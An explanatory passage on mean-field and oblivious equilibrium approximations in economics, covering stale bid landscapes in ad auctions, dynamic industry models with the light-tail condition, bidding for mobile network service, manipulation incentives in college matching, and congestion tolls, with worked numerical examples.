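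A platform also sees losing bids, so it can give advertisers a more complete landscape, but that landscape may be stale. Suppose an advertiser with a value of 0.8 sees a landscape in which nine rivals' bids are uniform between 0 and 0.9. She bids 0.72 and expects to win 13.4% of the time. If her rivals have since raised their bids by 20%, she wins only 2.6% of the time. Her best bid is still 0.72 because the distribution has kept its shape, but a budget plan based on the old landscape would be far off.

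The landscape can also become wrong because advertisers use it. If they all respond to yesterday's bids, the market itself runs the plain iteration that fails to converge. In the example with values of 0 and 1, suppose everyone with value 1 bid 0.4 yesterday. The landscape shows that 0.5 would win every auction and earn 0.5. If they all bid 0.5, they tie with each other and earn 0.375. In the next day's landscape, the best bid is 0.1. Real advertisers don't all react on the same day, and any who use longer records are in effect averaging. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, study bidders with fixed values who favour whichever bids would have done best on average so far. If at least three bidders share the highest value, bidding settles at an equilibrium. If two do, they play an equilibrium in nearly all rounds in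 the long run, but their strategies may never settle. If only one bidder has the highest value, even this weaker result can fail.

A platform could avoid the problem by recommending bids that remain sensible when everyone follows the recommendations, as the consistency condition requires. In *MESOB*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), most of them at Amazon, use a mean-field model to recommend bids in simulated ad auctions. They balance low exploitability against a wider objective that can include the platform's revenue and shoppers' satisfaction. The simulation assumes that advertisers follow the recommendations, although Guo and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may not. The more weight the platform gives to its own objective, the more an advertiser may gain by ignoring the recommendation, and if advertisers did so, bids would drift away from the distribution the platform had planned for.

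## Uses outside auctions

A mean-field belief can also be about things other than bids, such as the quality of competitors' products or the number of drivers on a road, as long as the choices people make in response to the belief make it true.

### Competition between firms

Economists use dynamic models of industries to predict, for instance, how a new regulation would affect the number and size of firms. In the framework Ericson and Pakes introduced in 1995, each firm has a state, such as the quality of its product, measured in whole numbers. Firms invest to raise their quality, with uncertain results, while new firms enter and others leave. A firm's profit depends on its own quality and on the number of competitors at each quality level.

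The usual solution is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which every firm responds optimally to the current state of every other firm. With 20 firms and 40 quality levels, each firm's strategy must cover quadrillions of combinations of states. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008) estimate in *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms* that storing a single strategy would take more than 20 million gigabytes of memory.

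They propose "oblivious equilibrium" instead. A firm knows its own quality and the long-run average number of firms at each quality level, but ignores its competitors' current quality levels. This average plays the role of G. Each firm's decisions about investing and leaving must be optimal given the average, and all firms' decisions together must reproduce that average. If any firms enter, a new firm's expected profit must also just cover the cost of entry.

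The average number of firms at a quality level equals the number that enter each year multiplied by the time a typical firm spends at that level. If four firms enter each year and each spends three years at level 2 over its lifetime, there are 12 firms at that level on average. The actual number has a Poisson distribution in the long run, so its standard deviation is about 3.5, or 29% of the average. In a market ten times as large, with an average of 120 firms at level 2, the standard deviation is only 9% of the average. Ignoring the current numbers therefore matters less in a large market. The computer only has to solve a problem with 40 states, however many firms there are.

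Weintraub and colleagues measure the error by how much a firm could gain by tracking all its competitors while they remained oblivious. This is the same idea as exploitability in an auction, except that they average the gain over the industry's long-run conditions. An oblivious firm may choose badly after a rare event, such as the sudden exit of half its competitors, but such events contribute little to the average. Oblivious equilibrium also can't represent tacit collusion, in which firms hold back because they expect competitors to retaliate.

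### The light-tail condition

This error can be large even when there are many firms. Weintraub and colleagues give the example of the software industry, where a strategy that ignored Microsoft, the dominant firm, would perform badly even if there were thousands of small competitors.

Their "light-tail" condition rules out such dominance. Let g(x) measure the influence of firms at quality level x, defined as the largest proportional effect on any firm's profit of a small change in the fraction of firms at that level. Let X be the quality of a randomly chosen firm. The condition is that g(x) is finite at every level and that for every ε above zero, there is a level z such that

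E[g(X) · 1{X > z}] ≤ ε in markets of every size.

Firms above some level z must be so rare that they have little effect on competition overall, even though each one is influential. The same z must work for all market sizes, which prevents a few firms from becoming ever more dominant as the market grows. If this condition and some technical assumptions hold, the gain from tracking competitors tends to zero as the market grows.

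Suppose, for example, that each consumer buys at most one product and consumers' tastes vary at random, as in the standard "logit" model of demand. A firm's influence g(x) is then proportional to xᶿ, where θ measures how much consumers care about quality. If θ is below 1, the condition holds as long as average quality stays below a fixed limit as the market grows. It can therefore hold in quite unequal industries, such as those where quality is lognormally distributed.

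The condition fails if firm sizes approach a Pareto distribution with parameter 1, which has an infinite average. The largest firm is then roughly twice the size of the second-largest, three times that of the third-largest, and so on. If these ratios held exactly, the largest of 1,000 firms would have 13% of the market, and the largest of a million would still have 7%.

### How many firms are enough?

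A limit theorem doesn't show whether the approximation is accurate for a particular industry. In *Computational Methods for Oblivious Equilibrium* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2010), the same researchers therefore show how to calculate an upper bound on the error by simulation after finding the oblivious equilibrium, which usually takes less than a minute to find, even with thousands of firms. They report that the approximation is often good with hundreds of firms, and sometimes with tens.

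However, the number of firms does not reliably predict how well the approximation works. In one of their examples, it works well even though the four largest firms have almost the whole market, while in another it needs more than a thousand firms. A researcher should therefore calculate the error for the particular industry, just as it is better to calculate exploitability directly for an auction with twenty bidders.

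Older models avoided tracking competitors by assuming infinitely many firms, each with a negligible market share. *Industry Dynamics* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2010) shows that oblivious equilibria approach the equilibria of such models in large markets, under a similar light-tail condition. Oblivious equilibrium is likely to be more accurate than these models for an industry with tens of firms, because it assumes a finite number of firms, each with a non-negligible market share.

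The original theorem also excludes shocks that affect all firms at once, such as a recession. The 2010 work on computation extends the method to include them and finds that it remains useful in many cases. For industries where a few firms dominate, *Oblivious equilibrium for concentrated industries* (Benkard, Jeziorski and Weintraub, 2015) lets every firm track the dominant ones and use averages only for the rest. In the paper's computational experiments, this approach generally performs well in highly concentrated markets. The approach is much like giving a dominant bidder its own distribution, except that firms respond to the dominant firm's current state.

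### Increasing returns to size

One drawback of the light-tail condition is that a researcher can check it only after finding the equilibrium. Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, look for conditions on the model itself that guarantee light tails. In their main example, the condition is that each increase in quality adds less to profit than the previous one.

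In a simplified version, every firm starts at quality level 1, and each further level costs $1 million and lasts five years. Over those five years, a firm at level q earns $10 million × (q/Q)ᶿ before paying for quality, where every competitor is at level Q. If the competitors are at level 5, the firm's profit after paying for quality is as follows.

| Firm's quality level | Profit if θ = 0.5 | Profit if θ = 1.5 |
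|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.5 million | $0.9 million |
| 5 | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| 10 | $5.1 million | $19.3 million |
| 20 | $1.0 million | $61.0 million |

When θ is 0.5, the firm does best at level 5. All its competitors reason the same way, so the belief that they are at level 5 is correct and the consistency condition holds. But when θ is 1.5, revenue eventually grows faster than cost, so the firm always wants to grow further, whatever level its competitors are at, and no level satisfies the consistency condition.

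Growth also makes a firm harder to ignore. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, and one has 100 times the quality of each of the others. If sales are proportional to qᶿ, it has 1% of the market when θ is 0.5 and half the market when θ is 1.5. If it closed and its customers moved to the other firms, their sales would rise by 1% in the first case. In the second, their sales would double, and an oblivious competitor would miss the change.

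In the full model, investment can fail, and quality can drop one level in any period. Adlakha and colleagues prove that if θ is below 1, an equilibrium exists, every equilibrium has light tails, and the gain from tracking competitors vanishes as the number of firms grows. If θ is 1 or more, firms may keep investing heavily however large they are, so the distribution of quality may never stabilize.

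They place no upper limit on quality, because a limit could hide this problem. If firms could not go above level 10, the simplified example would have an equilibrium with every firm at level 10, even when θ is 1.5. Each would earn $1 million, compared with $0.3 million for a firm that stayed at level 1. But this equilibrium would exist only because the researcher had set the limit.

Growth can also come from imitation. In a second model, a firm's quality is more likely to improve when other firms are ahead of it, as if it were investing up to γ more. Suppose quality slips with probability 0.2, and an effective investment of e succeeds with probability e/(1 + e). If γ is above 0.25, a firm that is far behind will improve on average even if it invests nothing. Adlakha and colleagues therefore require both γ below 0.25 in this case and θ below 1. In a third model, firms become more efficient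 as they produce more, and Adlakha and colleagues require that very experienced firms forget faster than they learn.

These conditions are sufficient, but Adlakha and colleagues do not prove that they are necessary. They expect the approximation to fail under increasing returns because a few firms would probably take over the market. The simplified example supports this, but it omits factors, such as a rising cost of quality, that could stop firms from growing even when θ is above 1.

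### Sharing a mobile network

In the phone network that Manjrekar and colleagues study, the belief is still about bids, but a bid depends on a queue of data instead of a value for an item. A base station can keep queues short by serving the longest one first, but it has to rely on each phone to report how much data is waiting to be uploaded, and the phone's apps would gain by exaggerating. Manjrekar and colleagues instead have the apps bid for service in second-price auctions.

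Let V(q) be an app's expected future cost when it has q units of data waiting. An app that wins gets rid of one unit, so it bids the expected saving,

β · E[V(q + A) − V(q − 1 + A)],

where A is the amount of new data that arrives and β is the probability that the app stays open. For example, suppose β is 0.9, no new data arrives, and the app considers only the next period's cost, which is the square of the queue length. With three units waiting it bids 0.9 × (9 − 4) = 4.5, and with ten it bids 17.1.

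Apps with longer queues bid more, whatever the distribution of rival bids, because delays become more costly as a queue grows. If all apps have the same costs and beliefs, the auction therefore serves the longest queue first. This holds even if their belief about G is wrong, although they may then bid too much or too little.

As the number of cells grows, the most an app could gain by deviating from the mean-field strategy tends to zero, but the theorem doesn't give a rate. Manjrekar and colleagues simulated 100,000 users, with ten in each cell. Repeatedly updating the bid distribution led to an equilibrium in fewer than 20 steps in all three settings. This shows that the equilibrium is easy to compute, but not how much an app could gain by deviating from it.

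### Matching students with colleges

Many school systems and job markets match people without prices. In student-proposing "deferred acceptance", each student applies to her first choice. Each college provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its capacity, and rejects the others, who apply to their next choices. This continues until no rejected student has anywhere left to apply.

Students can't gain by misreporting their preferences, but colleges sometimes can. Suppose two colleges, North and South, have one place each. Dora prefers North and Emma prefers South, while North prefers Emma and South prefers Dora. If everyone is honest, both students get their first choice. But if North claims that Dora is unacceptable, she applies to South, which rejects Emma to make room for her. Emma then applies to North, so North gets the student it prefers.

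In a large market, a college is unlikely to gain by misreporting its preferences or understating how many places it has, because a student it displaces will probably end up somewhere else. Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, assume that students' preferences are random and that each student lists only a limited number of colleges. As the number of colleges grows, the expected share of colleges that could gain by either kind of misreporting, if everyone else is honest, tends to zero.

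The assumption that lists are short is realistic in some markets. In the system that matches American medical graduates with hospitals, applicants list about 15 programmes out of more than 3,000. Kojima and Pathak also cite earlier simulations, based on data from this system, in which very few participants could have gained by misreporting.

The random preferences of students play a role similar to G here, but the result is not a mean-field equilibrium because it assumes that other colleges are honest without showing that honesty is best for them. Even if only a few colleges can gain by misreporting, they may gain a lot, and their misreports could give others a reason to respond. Kojima and Pathak therefore add a "sufficient thickness" condition, roughly that enough reasonably popular colleges have unfilled places. They then prove that honesty by everyone is an approximate equilibrium in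 a large market, which makes the assumption of honesty approximately consistent with the colleges' incentives.

Simulations suggest that a matching market needn't be very large before few participants can gain by misreporting their preferences. In *Approximate Strategy-Proofness in Large, Two-Sided Matching Markets*, a student course project, Ankile, Krange and Yagi (2019) simulated markets in which each participant has one partner. They measured the share of participants on the side receiving proposals who could gain by shortening their preference lists. When preferences were highly correlated, this share fell from about 16% with ten participants on each side to 0.01% with a hundred. At that rate, only about one in a hundred simulated markets of the larger size would contain a participant who could gain.

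Part of this decline is probably due to the length of the lists. The shortest lists had ten names, enough to rank everyone on the other side of a market of ten but only a tenth of the other side in a market of a hundred. Ankile and colleagues also found that longer lists created more opportunities to gain by misreporting, so a market of a hundred in which participants ranked everyone might be easier to manipulate than one with shorter lists.

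### Congestion charges

Drivers deciding whether to pay a toll need to predict how many others will pay it. Suppose drivers can take a detour that always lasts 60 minutes or a bridge with a $10 toll. The bridge crossing time rises linearly with the share of drivers who use it, from 20 minutes when it is empty to 60 when everyone takes it. Drivers value their time at between $0 and $60 an hour, spread uniformly.

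If a commuter expects a quarter of the others to use the bridge, she expects to save 30 minutes, which is worth the toll if she values her time at more than $20 an hour. But two-thirds of commuters value their time that highly, so this belief is inconsistent. If she expects half to use it, she expects to save 20 minutes and pays if she values her time at more than $30 an hour. Exactly half of commuters do, so this belief is consistent. Without a toll, everyone would use the bridge, and nobody would save any time.

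With a finite number of commuters, each driver adds slightly to the traffic, and the mean-field rule ignores this effect. If there are n commuters and all follow the rule, someone who takes the bridge saves 20 − 20/n minutes on average. The commuter with the most to gain by deviating values her time at just over $30 an hour and would gain about $10/n by taking the detour. This is 50 cents with twenty commuters and one cent with a thousand.

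The number of drivers on the bridge also varies from day to day. With twenty commuters, the standard deviation of the crossing time is more than 4 minutes. But as in the earlier example of drivers choosing between two roads, these variations cancel out on average, so the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

### Why auctions are harder

As in large auctions, people in these markets care about how many others make each choice but not who they are, and each person has little influence on the total. Neither condition holds when one firm dominates the market.

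Auctions add a sudden jump between losing and winning. By contrast, if a firm raises its quality by 1% when θ is 0.5, its sales rise by only about 0.5%, because consumers have different tastes and most still prefer some other product. Weintraub and colleagues rely on this smoothness when they assume that small changes in the mix of competitors have small effects on profits. Delays on the bridge are smooth in the same way, because one more driver slows the others only slightly.

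Tastes matter less as θ increases. A firm with 1% higher quality than an otherwise identical competitor would sell 2.7 times as much if θ were 100, and about 21,000 times as much if θ were 1,000. The market would then be almost an auction, with nearly all sales going to the highest-quality firm.

College places, like auctioned units, are indivisible, so one rejection can displace several students in turn. Kojima and Pathak show that such a chain is unlikely to bring a better student back to the college that started it. In an auction for many units, only uncertainty about the cut-off smooths the jump between losing and winning.
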